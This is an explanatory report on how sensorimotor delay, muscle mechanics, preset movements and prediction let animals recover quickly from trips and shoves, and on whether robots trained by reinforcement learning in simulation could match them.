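# Why animals react quickly and reliably, and whether artificial agents can be trained to do the same

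## What fast and robust mean for an animal or a robot

A reaction is fast if it corrects a movement soon after something goes wrong, and robust if it still does so when the ground, load or light changes. Animals depend on such reactions to stay upright, catch food and escape predators, and roboticists have tried for decades to build them into machines. Physiologists and roboticists use many of the same words in different senses, so a comparison has to start by defining them.

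A 20 kg dog is trotting through a wood when one paw, swinging forward, catches on a root. Receptors in the skin and in the stretched muscles fire, and nerves carry the signals to the spinal cord. Circuits there select a pattern of muscle commands, and the leg bends, clears the root and lands. The landing produces new signals, and the loop of sensing, deciding and moving runs again.

Physiologists call this response the stumbling corrective reaction. It does not require the brain, because it also occurs in cats whose spinal cords have been cut. Merlet, Jéhannin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory Perturbations from Hindlimb Cutaneous Afferents Generate Coordinated Functional Responses*, imitated the bump in seven cats walking on a treadmill. They sent an 88-millisecond train of electrical pulses into the nerve that serves the top of the hind paw. In mid-swing, the pulses made the leg flex further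 and the toes rise higher, and the other three legs took over more of the support. In mid-stance, with the paw on the ground, the same pulses had only slight effects. So the spinal circuits' response to a touch depends on where the leg is in its step.

Engineers have built a similar loop into a powered artificial knee. In *A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery responses*, the controller detects a disturbance while the leg is swinging forward, then either bends the knee further to clear the obstacle or puts the foot down and lifts it higher on the next step.

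An *embodied agent* is an animal, a robot or a simulated body that senses its surroundings and acts on them through movement. The definition includes the body because its physical properties help produce movement. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an essay on embodiment in neuroscience, describes a dead trout that undulates in a current and then surges upstream toward a rock. A *perturbation* is a change in the body, the surroundings or the sensor signals that the agent did not choose, such as a root underfoot, a gust of wind, a sore toe or mud on a camera.

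### First reaction and finished correction

Reaction speed can be measured in at least two ways. *Sensorimotor delay* is the time from a physical event to the first change in force that the nervous system or controller makes in response. *Response time* is the time from the event until the corrective movement is complete. Force marks the end of the sensorimotor delay better than visible movement does, because force can change while the movement looks the same. *Control of limb loading during active horizontal perturbations*, a study of trotting rats on a platform that jerks forwards or backwards, reports many steps in which this happened.

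For a simple reflex one can add up the delay by hand. In the stretch reflex, the fastest neural response in a mammal's leg, a stretched muscle excites a sensory nerve fibre. That fibre excites a motor fibre across a single synapse (a junction between two nerve cells) in the spinal cord, and the motor fibre makes the muscle pull back. Most of the neural time goes on distance:

conduction time = nerve length ÷ conduction speed

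*Scaling of sensorimotor control in terrestrial mammals* (More, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2010) measured top nerve conduction speeds of 42 metres per second in shrews and 70 in an elephant, so 60 is a fair guess for a dog. If the nerve path from calf to spinal cord is 40 cm long, a signal takes 0.8 ÷ 60 = 0.013 seconds, or 13 ms, to travel the 80 cm there and back. The synapse adds less than 1 ms.

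More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, pooled measurements from many species and estimated each step of the reflex, fitting a formula to body mass where the data allowed. Their formula for conduction time, 5.3 × M^0.30 ms with M in kilograms, also gives 13 ms for a 20 kg dog. The whole sum looks like this:

| Step in the stretch reflex of a 20 kg dog | Time (ms) |
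|---|---|
| Receptor in the muscle fires | 0.6 |
| Signal travels to the spinal cord and back | 13.0 |
| Signal crosses one synapse | 0.7 |
| Signal crosses from nerve to muscle | 0.9 |
| Muscle activates and begins to pull | 8.1 |
| **Event to first force** | **23.3** |
| Force climbs to its peak | 32.0 |
| **Event to peak force** | **55.3** |

The decimals only make the column add up. The sensing figure comes from a single species, and the muscle figures could be off by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4. Still, the sum fits a separate measurement reasonably well. The same formulas predict electrical activity in a 5 kg cat's muscle about 10 ms after the nerve is stimulated. Merlet and colleagues saw the earliest activity at 8 to 10 ms, although they measured a skin reflex, which takes a somewhat different route.

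A copper wire would carry a signal over the same 80 cm in a few nanoseconds, so a robot's delays come from its sensors, computation and motors.

The sensorimotor delay defined above ends at first force. More and Donelan measure up to peak force, and later papers from Donelan's laboratory call that whole span the sensorimotor delay. Published figures can therefore differ for the same reflex in the same dog, which takes 23 ms to reach first force and 55 ms to reach peak force.

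Neither number includes the time it takes to move the paw over the root. In cats, the earliest muscle responses move the leg away from the obstacle and later ones correct its path, according to *A sensory signal related to left-right symmetry*. Because the leg has mass, muscles also need time to accelerate it and then stop it. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020) call this time inertial delay in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*. In *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026) simulated a foreleg swinging 30 degrees after a trip. For a 20 kg animal, their formulas give a response time of 127 ms with the fastest possible preset command and 373 ms with a controller that keeps correcting the movement from delayed signals. Both figures include an initial wait of about 58 ms.

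Whether 127 ms is fast depends on the event. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan point out that a snakebite can be as deadly to a large animal as to a small one, so the absolute time matters in that case. After a trip at a gallop, the correction time matters as a share of the leg's swing, which lasts longer in larger animals.

The gap between 127 and 373 ms reflects two ways of controlling a movement, which animals use at the same time. *Feedback control* keeps correcting a movement from sensed error, such as the difference between where the leg is and where it should be. *Feedforward control* runs a command prepared in advance without using sensing to correct it during the movement, so any error in the command remains until something else corrects it. Feedback can correct its own errors, but because of nerve delays it uses old information, which limits what it can stabilise alone, as the review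 *Mechanical control* explains.

They also have *preflexes*, which are immediate mechanical responses of muscle, tendon and skeleton to a disturbance, before any nerve signal can act. In *Not so fast* (2018), a news release about the reflex measurements, Donelan suspects that small animals rely on preflexes when they step in a hole, and that their bodies counter the disturbance without help from the nervous system.

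### Robustness and its neighbours

*Robustness* is how well performance holds up over a stated set of perturbations. The set has to be stated because a robot may be robust to pushes below a certain force, or to floors within a certain range of slipperiness, and fail outside those limits. *Brittleness* is a large loss of performance after a change that seems small. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of AI systems that learned to beat people at the video game *Breakout* from the pixels and the score alone, but whose play could be ruined by a slight change to the rules or to a few pixels.

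Reliability, unlike robustness, is how consistently an agent succeeds when conditions stay the same. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether the company's humanoid could handle any set of stairs or doorway. "Not reliably," Hurst said. In this report's terms, his answer concerns robustness, since the question was about *any* stairs. According to the article, a humanoid can probably manage a particular set of stairs or a particular door, but not all of them. Conversely, a robot that falls on four climbs in ten on every staircase is robust to a change of staircase but unreliable.

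Adaptation is a change in the agent's behaviour during use. Wilshin, Reeve and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal quasi-static stability predicts changes in dog gait on rough terrain*, found that dogs on rough ground spend more time in stable patterns of movement. This adaptation plausibly makes them more robust. But robustness doesn't always require adaptation, since a springy leg can absorb a bump without any change in behaviour. An agent can also adapt without having been robust, like a dog that falls ten times on a frozen pond before it manages to stay upright.

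Generalisation to new tasks means doing something the agent never practised. A robot that climbs every staircase in a city may be unable to open a door. A robot can also generalise to new tasks without being robust, as can happen with a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that a robot with such a model, given the words "I'm thirsty", can generate the steps for fetching a drink, which programmers once had to write out by hand. Yet these models mostly learn to move between positions, not to control force, so a small error that does no harm to a steel egg will break a real one.

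### How a machine learns to react

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent senses into what it does. Roboticists once wrote policies by hand, using simplified equations of the robot's physics. Now they often train them with *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number, such as the metres walked without a fall, and a learning program adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely.

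A robot that is starting to learn falls constantly, and falls break robots. Roboticists therefore do most of this training in *simulation*, where a computer program calculates how the body would move. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the idea in *The Universal Robot* (1991), long before it was practical. He imagined a robot that would practice making beef Stroganoff in a simulated kitchen, adjusting its program each time its elbow hit the cabinet, before it cooked the real dish. He expected such robots between 2020 and 2030.

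The *training distribution* is the range of situations an agent met in training, with their frequencies. Much brittleness appears when an agent meets situations at or beyond the edge of that range. Zador and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has no basis for avoiding a crate falling off a truck unless its training included falling crates, and that may then brake just as hard for an empty plastic bag. Training in simulation adds another problem, because simulated friction, motors and sensors never quite match real ones. The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance that results when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. One remedy, *domain randomisation*, is to train across many simulated worlds whose physics, appearance and delays vary at random, in the hope that the real world will fall somewhere among them.

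### Moravec's paradox and the embodied Turing test

Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s, programs that did pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. He concluded that reasoning is, in an absolute sense, much easier than perceiving and acting, which people fail to notice because nearly everyone can see and walk. He attributed this to evolution. Survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on rational thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand, so the brain is superb at seeing and moving and rather bad at reasoning.

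The observation became known as Moravec's paradox. At a conference that Fortune (2025) reported on, the investor Stephanie Zhan paraphrased it to explain why humanoid robots that can do backflips struggle with stairs.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Narayanan argues that researchers find the first kind dull and the second hopeless, so they discuss only the remaining tasks, which makes it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. He also points to computer vision, which was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012.

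This criticism seems right when applied to a general law. It matters less for a narrower comparison, such as whether a robot recovers from a stumble as well as a dog, because the answer does not depend on how hard chess is. The vision example does weaken the evolutionary explanation, however, because seeing is a very old skill and engineers still made rapid progress on it once they had the right method and enough computing power.

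Zador and colleagues turned the same contrast into a research goal. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In their *embodied Turing test*, an artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a real animal's of the same species. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver has to build a dam and an artificial squirrel has to jump through trees. They proposed starting with worms and flies, then moving through fish and rodents to primates, using recordings of real animals as the standard. In 2023 they judged that no system was close to passing.

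The test is a good target, but it doesn't measure fast, robust reaction well. A robot passes by resembling a real animal, so a robot dog that recovered from trips twice as fast as a real dog would fail. A judge who watched the robot only on familiar ground would also learn little about its robustness.

### The argument in four premises

Moravec's explanation and the hopes now placed in simulation suggest an argument:

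1. Animals react fast and robustly.
2. Artificial agents do not.
3. Evolution explains the difference.
4. Training in rich environments could replace what evolution supplied.

If all four premises hold, the right training could give artificial agents the reactions that animals have.

A dog's 23 ms is slow compared with electronics, so the claim that animals react quickly and robustly needs qualifying. "Robustly" also has to mean under the perturbations that dogs commonly meet. Whether artificial agents can do the same depends on the machine and the task, and also on the date, because robots are improving quickly.

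Evolution shaped animals' legs and tendons, wired their spinal circuits, and gave them a capacity to learn from little experience. If springy legs account for most of the difference between animals and robots, designers would have to build them into the robot, because training a better policy can't supply them. Roboticists disagree about how much of the trouble lies in the body. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person operates it remotely, which suggests that the missing part is control. This evidence is stronger for handling objects than for recovering from a stumble, where the operator's reaction time would limit the robot. Tedrake's MIT colleague Pulkit Agrawal stressed that robot bodies remain stiff and heavy compared with human ones.

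The claim about training is the boldest, and it does not follow from the other three. Zador and colleagues also hold that evolution gave animals a head start, but they conclude that researchers should study the circuits that evolved and borrow from them. They report growing doubt among AI researchers that scaling up current methods will be enough. A supporter of training can reply that a policy only needs to match the result of evolution, not repeat its history. That reply would no longer be convincing if agents trained in increasingly varied worlds kept failing at the first change their designers had not anticipated.

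## How delay limits the control of a moving body

In the simulated trip of a 20 kg animal, feedback control took 373 ms and the preset command took 127 ms, although both waited about 58 ms before the muscles pulled. The feedback controller is slower because it has to push gently. If it pushed hard in response to readings that old, the leg would swing past its target and back again.

### Why old information calls for gentle correction

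Suppose a leg is 10 degrees from where it should be, and a controller moves it once per time step. Each correction equals the latest measured error multiplied by a fixed number, the *gain*. If the measurement is up to date, a gain of 1 removes the whole error in one step. The table shows the error, in degrees, when each measurement arrives one step late.

| Step | No delay, gain 1 | Late, gain 1 | Late, gain 1.5 | Late, gain 0.25 |
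|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −20 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | −12.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 36.3 | 1.1 |

With a gain of 1, the leg is exactly on target at step 2. But the controller uses the measurement from step 1, when the error was still 10 degrees, so it pushes the leg another 10 degrees and overshoots. It also corrects the overshoot late, so the leg swings back and forth forever. With a gain of 1.5, each swing is larger than the last. The largest gain that avoids overshoot is 0.25, but it needs nine steps to reduce the error to no more than 2% of its starting value, a task that took one step without the delay.

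A real leg is harder to control than this, because muscles set its acceleration and not its position. Once it is moving, it keeps moving after the push ends. Engineers deal with this by adding a brake that depends on speed, which gives *proportional-derivative control*, one of the most common control laws:

torque(t) = Kp × [target angle − angle(t − T)] − Kd × angular speed(t − T)

The gain Kp sets how much torque (turning force) the controller applies for each degree of error, and Kd sets how hard it brakes for each unit of speed. Both terms use readings that are out of date by the delay T, so the pull and the braking both come late. If Kp is too high, the leg reaches its target at speed before the braking has built up. If Kd is too high, the controller keeps braking a leg that has already stopped, which throws it backwards. The delay therefore limits both gains, and low gains mean weak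 torques and slow movements.

Animal reflexes behave the same way. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Weiland and colleagues artificially lengthened the delay in the reflex that controls a stick insect's leg joint. As the delay grew, the leg began to tremble.

### Trips and shoves from 1 gram to 10 tonnes

A feedback controller could be slow because its information is old or because the muscles it drives are weak. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues simulated mammals of ten sizes, from 1 gram to 10 tonnes, to find out which matters more.

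In the leg-swing task, an animal has tripped early in a stride and must move its front leg to a new position. The leg is a rigid pendulum hanging from the shoulder. It starts at rest 15 degrees to one side of the vertical and must come to rest 15 degrees to the other. In the posture task, a standing animal is shoved forwards. The body is a single mass balanced on a rigid leg, and the ankle muscles of all four legs must bring it back upright and stop it there. The shove is faster for larger animals, rising from about 0.26 metres per second for a 1 kg animal to 0.58 for a 70 kg one.

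The feedback controller in both tasks follows the delayed law above, with torque capped at what the muscles can produce. In the leg-swing task, it also applies a constant torque to hold the leg up against gravity at the end of the swing. For each animal, a search program found the gains that gave the fastest response without overshoot. The leg-swing response counted as complete once the leg stayed within 0.6 degrees of its target, which is 2% of the full movement.

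The feedforward controller applies full muscle torque towards the target, then switches to full torque the other way in time to stop there. Engineers call this bang-bang control, and no command from the nervous system could complete the movement sooner with the same muscles. But it requires exact values for the leg's weight, the muscles' strength and the required movement, which the simulation supplies. Its movement times are therefore a lower limit on what an animal could achieve.

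To separate the effect of delay from that of strength, the researchers also simplified the feedback model by removing gravity and counting time in delays. With unlimited muscle force, the best possible gains took 7.09 delays to settle. The torque never rose above

0.16 × moment of inertia × angle to be moved ÷ delay²

where the moment of inertia measures how hard the leg is to turn. Any strength beyond that peak is useless to this controller. Muscles too weak to reach the peak cut off the top of the accelerating push, and the response begins to slow gradually. Below about half the peak torque, they cut off the braking push as well, and response times rise more steeply.

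For the front leg of a 1 kg animal, the formula gives a peak torque of about 0.02 newton-metres. The shoulder muscles can produce 0.54 newton-metres, so the controller uses about 4% of their strength. For a 70 kg animal, it uses about 7%. The peak torque is inversely proportional to the square of the delay, so halving the delay would let the controller use four times as much torque.

The full leg-swing model includes gravity and gives simple formulas in terms of body mass M, in kilograms. The time available is how long a leg takes to swing forward at top sprinting speed. The delay lasts until the muscle reaches peak force. All times are in milliseconds.

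| Leg-swing task | Formula | 5 g | 1 kg | 70 kg | 5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor delay | 31 M^0.21 | 10 | 31 | 76 | 185 |
| Feedforward response | 62 M^0.24 | 17 | 62 | 172 | 479 |
| Time available | 148 M^0.17 | 60 | 148 | 305 | 630 |
| Feedback response | 199 M^0.21 | 65 | 199 | 485 | 1,190 |

At every size in the table, feedback is too late but feedforward is in time. The feedback response time grows with the same exponent as the delay because it is always about 6.4 times as long as the delay, close to the factor of 7 in the simplified model.

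This result is firmer for large animals than for small ones. A 70 kg animal's feedback would have to be 37% faster to meet the deadline, but a 5 gram shrew misses it by only 5 ms. When the researchers relaxed the 2% tolerance to 4%, feedback times fell by 8%, which is enough for the shrew to meet the deadline. Tightening it to 1% raised them by 75%. The deadline is also a choice. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan, who used the same one in 2020, note that an animal might have even less time, or might recover more slowly by spreading the correction over several legs and strides. Their paper prints the exponent for the time available as 0.13, although the ratios it reports fit 0.17 better. With 0.13, a 70 kg animal would have 257 ms, and its feedback would still be too slow.

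The posture task gives similar results. For an animal of mass M in kilograms, feedback control takes 239 M^0.22 ms and feedforward control takes 95 M^0.28 ms, while a body dropped from leg height reaches the ground in 182 M^0.19 ms. At 70 kg, these times are roughly 610, 310 and 410 ms, so only feedforward control is fast enough. Above about a tonne, even feedforward control is too slow. This deadline is strict, though, because a body that topples over a stiff leg takes longer to reach the ground than one that drops straight down.

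### The time it takes to move mass

Feedforward control is about four times as fast as feedback in the smallest animals' leg swings, but only 2.3 times as fast in the largest. The reason is the inertial delay of moving the limb itself. If the muscles pull at full strength for the first half of the movement and brake at full strength for the second, then, ignoring gravity,

inertial delay = 2 × √(moment of inertia × angle ÷ torque)

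For the 1 kg animal's 30-degree swing, the inertial delay is 31 ms, the same as the sensorimotor delay, and the two add up to the 62 ms in the table. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan chose 30 degrees as their example because it makes the two delays equal. The inertial delay is inversely proportional to the square root of the torque, so muscles that produce twice the torque shorten it by only 30%, to 22 ms.

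As animals get larger, their legs' inertia increases faster than their muscles' torque. The inertial delay, which is the time taken to move the leg, therefore grows with body mass as M^0.28 in the leg swing. This is faster than the growth of the sensorimotor delay, which is the time taken to sense and activate the muscles. The inertial delay is the longer of the two for swings of more than 63 degrees in a 5 gram shrew and more than 9 degrees in a 5 tonne elephant.

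Feedforward control's advantage over feedback control is greatest for small, quick corrections. A longer movement takes more time under bang-bang (feedforward) control but hardly any more under proportional-derivative (feedback) control, because twice the error produces twice the torque. When Mohamed Thangal and colleagues extended the swing to 180 degrees, feedforward times rose by 66% and feedback times fell by 6%. At 1 kg, this reduced feedforward's advantage from a factor of 3.2 to 1.8.

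### Would a better controller do better?

These results come from a computer model with many simplifications. Each body has one joint and one pair of opposing muscles, which reach full force instantly after the delay. The signals take the simplest reflex route, through a single synapse. Shoulder muscle strength is based on measurements of the triceps, which mainly moves the elbow, because nobody had published the necessary figures for the shoulder. The model also leaves out the body's mechanical preflexes. The researchers suggest testing the model's predictions in live animals by cooling a nerve, which would slow its signals and lengthen the delay.

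A more serious objection is that comparing feedforward with a feedback controller that cannot predict might make feedback look worse than it is. Engineers have controllers, such as the *Smith predictor*, that use a model of the body to work out its present state from old readings. These controllers don't have to be so gentle, and they can even use full muscle force in the bang-bang manner.

Mohamed Thangal and colleagues accept that predictive controllers can compensate for delay. They assumed that the few synapses of a spinal reflex do not carry out such calculations, and they say prediction probably happens in slower pathways through the brain. That is reasonable for the first tens of milliseconds after a trip, but it remains an assumption. The study therefore supports only the claim that simple feedback, without prediction, is too slow for the most urgent corrections.

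Some evidence suggests that people use simple delayed feedback even when prediction would make the task easier. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) had 31 people balance a 90 cm stick on a cart that slid along a rail. They also simulated the task with a delay of 230 ms, using either plain delayed feedback or a predictor. Prediction worked over a much wider range of gains, but plain delayed feedback better matched people's movements, both in 25 novices and in 6 people who had practised for many days. An earlier study of experts balancing a stick on a fingertip had pointed to prediction. Nagy and colleagues suggest that people rely on prediction when they cannot see the stick well enough, as when it tips towards or away from them. Both studies tested deliberate movements guided by sight, so their results don't show what a spinal reflex can do.

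### A limit that no controller escapes

An upright body tends to fall even if nothing pushes it, whereas a leg hanging from a shoulder stays put. Once a stick balanced on a palm begins to fall, its tilt grows by the same factor in every equal interval of time. If the growth rate is p per second, the tilt grows by a factor of e^(pT) during a delay of T seconds, where e is about 2.718, so the controller has to correct a tilt that is already that much larger. Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues (2014), in *To react or not to react?*, derive this factor for a virtual stick that people balance on a screen.

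Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, turn this intuition into a theorem using decades-old control theory. Every measurement of the stick's position contains some error, or noise, and the controller moves the stick in response as if the noise were real movement. At the noise frequency with the largest effect, the stick moves by at least e^(pT) times the size of the noise, however the controller is designed.

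The proof treats the stick and controller as linear, which is accurate for small tilts. Let A(s) be the amplification at frequency s, with s extended to complex numbers. Any controller that keeps the stick up must make A equal 1 at s = p. The delay multiplies A by e^(−sT), which is e^(−pT) at s = p, so the other factor in A must equal e^(pT) there. By the maximum modulus principle, a theorem about complex functions, that factor must be at least as large somewhere among the ordinary frequencies. At those frequencies a delay changes a signal's timing but not its size, so the size of A must also reach at least e^(pT).

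For a uniform stick much lighter than the arm that holds it, the growth rate is

p = √(g ÷ effective length)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and the effective length is two-thirds of the real one. A 1 m stick has a growth rate of 3.8 per second, so its tilt doubles every 0.18 seconds. A 0.25 m stick has a rate of 7.7 and doubles in 0.09 seconds. The smallest possible worst-case amplification is then:

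| Stick | Delay of 200 ms | Delay of 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.2 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 m | 4.6 | 1.17 |

A delay of 200 ms is near the top of the 80 to 220 ms range quoted for balancing a stick on a fingertip in *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* (Yoshikawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016). A delay of 20 ms is about what the formula above gives for the reflex of a 100 gram mammal. Shortening the stick more than doubles the least possible amplification when the delay is 200 ms, but hardly changes it when the delay is 20 ms. Short sticks are harder for people to balance than long ones, which is easy to check with an extendable pointer.

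Control also depends on where a person looks, and a poorly placed sensor can impair control more than a long delay. The figures in the table hold if the person watches a point at least two-thirds of the way up the stick. If they watch a point one-third of the way up the 1 m stick, with the rest out of sight, Leong and Doyle's formula gives a minimum of about 12.6 at 200 ms, instead of 2.2. If they could see only their own hand, they could not balance the stick at all.

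Leong and Doyle also describe a quick demonstration that delay, not muscle, is often the limit. A hand shaken in front of a still face looks blurred. If the hand stays still and the head shakes at the same rate, the hand looks much sharper. The same eye muscles work in both cases, but when the head moves, a fast reflex from the balance organs of the inner ear steers the eyes. Following a moving hand depends on slower visual processing.

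The theorem gives the best that any controller could achieve. Simple proportional-derivative control runs out earlier. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest stick it can keep upright:

shortest length = ¾ × g × T²

With a delay of 200 ms, the shortest stick this kind of controller can balance is 0.29 m long, so it cannot balance the 0.25 m stick in the table, although a better controller could in principle. With a delay of 20 ms, the shortest is 3 mm.

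The same formula assumes perfectly chosen gains. With a delay of about 0.3 seconds, such a controller could balance a stick as short as 0.7 m. If its response to the stick's angle might be wrong by 10%, the stick must be at least about 1.7 m long. Delay therefore reduces robustness as well as speed, because it leaves less room for other errors.

Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse. The participants' reaction delay averaged 270 ms, and the equipment added 122 ms. The researchers then added up to 300 ms more, in steps of 50 ms, and looked for the shortest stick each person could balance for 20 seconds. In 21 of the 27 people, that length closely followed the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts. Everyone needed a stick longer than the theoretical minimum, as expected if nobody's gains are perfect. All the participants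 were beginners on their first day, so the results are weak evidence about experts.

A spinal reflex is fast enough, in principle, for steady standing. With the posture model's figures for leg length and delay, the general limit gives a minimum amplification of about 1.3 for both a 1 kg and a 70 kg animal. Larger animals have longer delays, but they also fall more slowly, and the two effects nearly cancel. Delay is a greater problem for sudden, large disturbances, which leave little time to respond, and for simple controllers that need about seven times the delay to deal with them.

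Prediction helps with part of this problem. Karashchuk, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model*, built a simulated fruit fly whose leg controllers predict where the joints will be once the delay has passed. Undisturbed, it walked realistically with any delay they tried. When they jolted its legs at random, about ten times a second, its walking stayed close to that of real flies only while the total delay was below about 45 ms, regardless of how the delay was split between sensing and the muscles. Although a controller can predict the effects of its own commands, it cannot correct for a jolt until the sensory signal reaches it.

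Measurements in real flies suggest a delay of about 10 ms for sensing and 30 ms for the muscles, which would put flies just inside the limit. But the simulated legs weren't springy like real ones, so a real fly may tolerate longer delays than the simulated one.

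## Responses from body mechanics, preset movements and prediction

Real legs are springy, unlike the simulated fly's, and a spring pushes back as soon as something displaces it, without needing a nerve signal. Animals also make up for slow nerves by using movements prepared in advance and by predicting sensory information before it arrives.

### How an active muscle resists a disturbance

A muscle's force depends on the nerve signal that activates it, the muscle's length, and how fast that length is changing. Suppose a calf muscle is shortening at a fifth of its top speed when an awkward landing stretches it at that speed instead. According to *Mechanical control*, its force at least triples even though the nerve signal stays the same. Length has a smaller effect. A muscle shorter than its best working length gets stronger when stretched, which also opposes the stretch.

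An active muscle therefore works roughly like the proportional-derivative controller described above with the delay T set to zero. The effect of length corresponds to the gain Kp, and the effect of speed to Kd. Muscles with slanted fibres also adjust their gearing automatically. Under a light load, the fibres rotate as they shorten, so the whole muscle shortens faster than its fibres do. Under a heavy load, they rotate less, which favours force over speed.

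The nervous system still influences preflexes, because a muscle's resistance depends on how active it already is. For this reason, *Understanding the Agility of Running Birds* (Daley, 2018) calls the common term "passive dynamics" somewhat misleading. Animals can tune their preflexes through experience by choosing which muscles to activate before a disturbance.

### Cockroaches pushed sideways

Jindrich and Full (2002), in *Dynamic stabilization of rapid hexapedal locomotion*, mounted tiny cannons on the backs of cockroaches and fired them as the animals ran. A spark ignited about 3 mg of black powder, which fired a steel ball to the right and pushed the animal to the left for less than 10 ms. The push gave the cockroach sideways momentum equal to about 80% of its forward momentum, and a sideways speed nearly ten times its usual peak.

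On average, the sideways speed began to fall 13 ms after the push started and was back to normal after 27 ms. A step lasted about 50 ms, so a cockroach could recover without putting a new set of feet down. It did so in five of the seven trials with a push early in a step, but in none of the four with a push late in a step. The timing and order of the leg movements did not change detectably.

A reflex would have had trouble acting this quickly. In a smaller, faster species of cockroach, the escape signal takes at least 6.5 ms to reach the muscles after the stimulus. The muscles of the species used in the cannon experiment then need almost 10 ms to start producing force. The total is about 16 ms, slightly more than the 13 ms observed. But the observed time varied by about 5 ms between trials, and Jindrich and Full did not record muscle activity, so the timing alone can't rule out a very fast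 reflex.

The pattern of the recovery is further evidence for mechanics. Jindrich and Full fitted each trial with the formula for a spring and a damper:

sideways acceleration = −k × displacement − b × sideways speed

The formula accounted for about 74% of the measured acceleration. Multiplying the average k by the mass of the cockroach and cannon gives a stiffness of 15 newtons per metre, close to the 16 predicted from earlier measurements of undisturbed running, in which the body sways slightly from side to side. The springiness cockroaches use in ordinary running could therefore explain most of the recovery.

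Other parts of the movement took longer to recover. The body's turning returned to normal in about 40 ms. When the push disturbed the forward speed, the speed took about 100 ms to recover or did not recover during the trial. Only 11 of 237 trials met the criteria for analysis. On smooth surfaces, cockroaches did not recover within a step, presumably because a slipping foot has nothing to push against.

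A later experiment recorded muscle activity, but for a different disturbance. In Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrian* (2015), cockroaches ran over obstacles up to three times their hip height with no detectable change in the activity of key control muscles. The activity did change on larger obstacles, so mechanics alone were no longer enough.

### Guinea fowl and the hidden drop

A bird running on two legs has less support than a cockroach on six. In *Running over rough terrain*, Daley, Usherwood and colleagues (2006) trained five guinea fowl to run along an 8 m runway at about 3 metres per second. In some trials, the middle of the runway was 8.5 cm lower (41% of the bird's leg length), and white tissue paper hid the drop. The foot tore through the paper and reached the ground 26 ms late.

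In 19 hidden drops, the birds stumbled once and never fell. But they did not recover fully within the step, and their bodies sank by an average of 5 cm, or 60% of the drop. In nine trials, most of the energy from the lost height went into forward speed, and in seven, the leg muscles absorbed most of it. In the other three trials, all with the smallest bird, the body mostly kept falling until the next foot landed.

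The birds did worse when they could see the drop. In 20 trials, they stumbled in four, falling in two of those, and stopped completely in another six. The visible drop was new to them, so these results don't show that sight is a handicap. Daley reports that guinea fowl with plenty of practice kept up their speed over a visible drop and handled it much as they had the hidden one.

Daley, Voloshina and Biewener (2009) implanted sensors in the calf muscles of six birds for *The role of intrinsic muscle mechanics in the neuromuscular control*. After the hidden drop, the muscle's peak force while the foot was on the ground was 81% lower than in level running, but its electrical activity did not differ significantly. A reflex needs about 40 ms to change the force, a third of the time the foot spends on the ground, and most of the change happened before then.

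The weak push helps the bird, which gains speed as it falls. A strong push-off would add more speed, whereas a weakly pulling muscle that stretches under load absorbs energy. The low force is odd, though, because stretching normally raises a muscle's force. Daley, Voloshina and Biewener suggest that the muscle was weak because it had just shortened a lot while the foot was breaking through the paper. Most large muscle simulations leave out this effect of a muscle's recent history.

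Nerves contributed more in the next stride, when the bird stepped back up to the runway. The muscle's activity rose along with its force, and by the stride after that, 12 of the 13 measurements were back to normal. Nerves may also have contributed slightly during the drop itself. Each bird encountered only two or three hidden drops, too few to reveal a slight change in muscle activity, and some slower runs did show larger changes.

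### Movements prepared in advance

The guinea fowl's recovery also depends on a preset movement. Before its foot lands, the leg starts to sweep backwards on a regular schedule. If the ground is lower than expected, the leg sweeps for longer and lands at a steeper angle, which reduces the load on it even though no sensor has detected the hole. A faster sweep reduces the load more, but over a deep hole the leg may swing too far and miss the ground. According to Daley, birds compromise by using an intermediate speed.

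Some joints follow the preset movement more closely than others. In *Running stability is enhanced by a proximo-distal gradient in joint neuromechanical control*, Daley, Felix and Biewener (2007) found that after a hidden drop, the hip and knee did about the same work as in level running, while the work of the ankle and toe joints changed quickly with the load.

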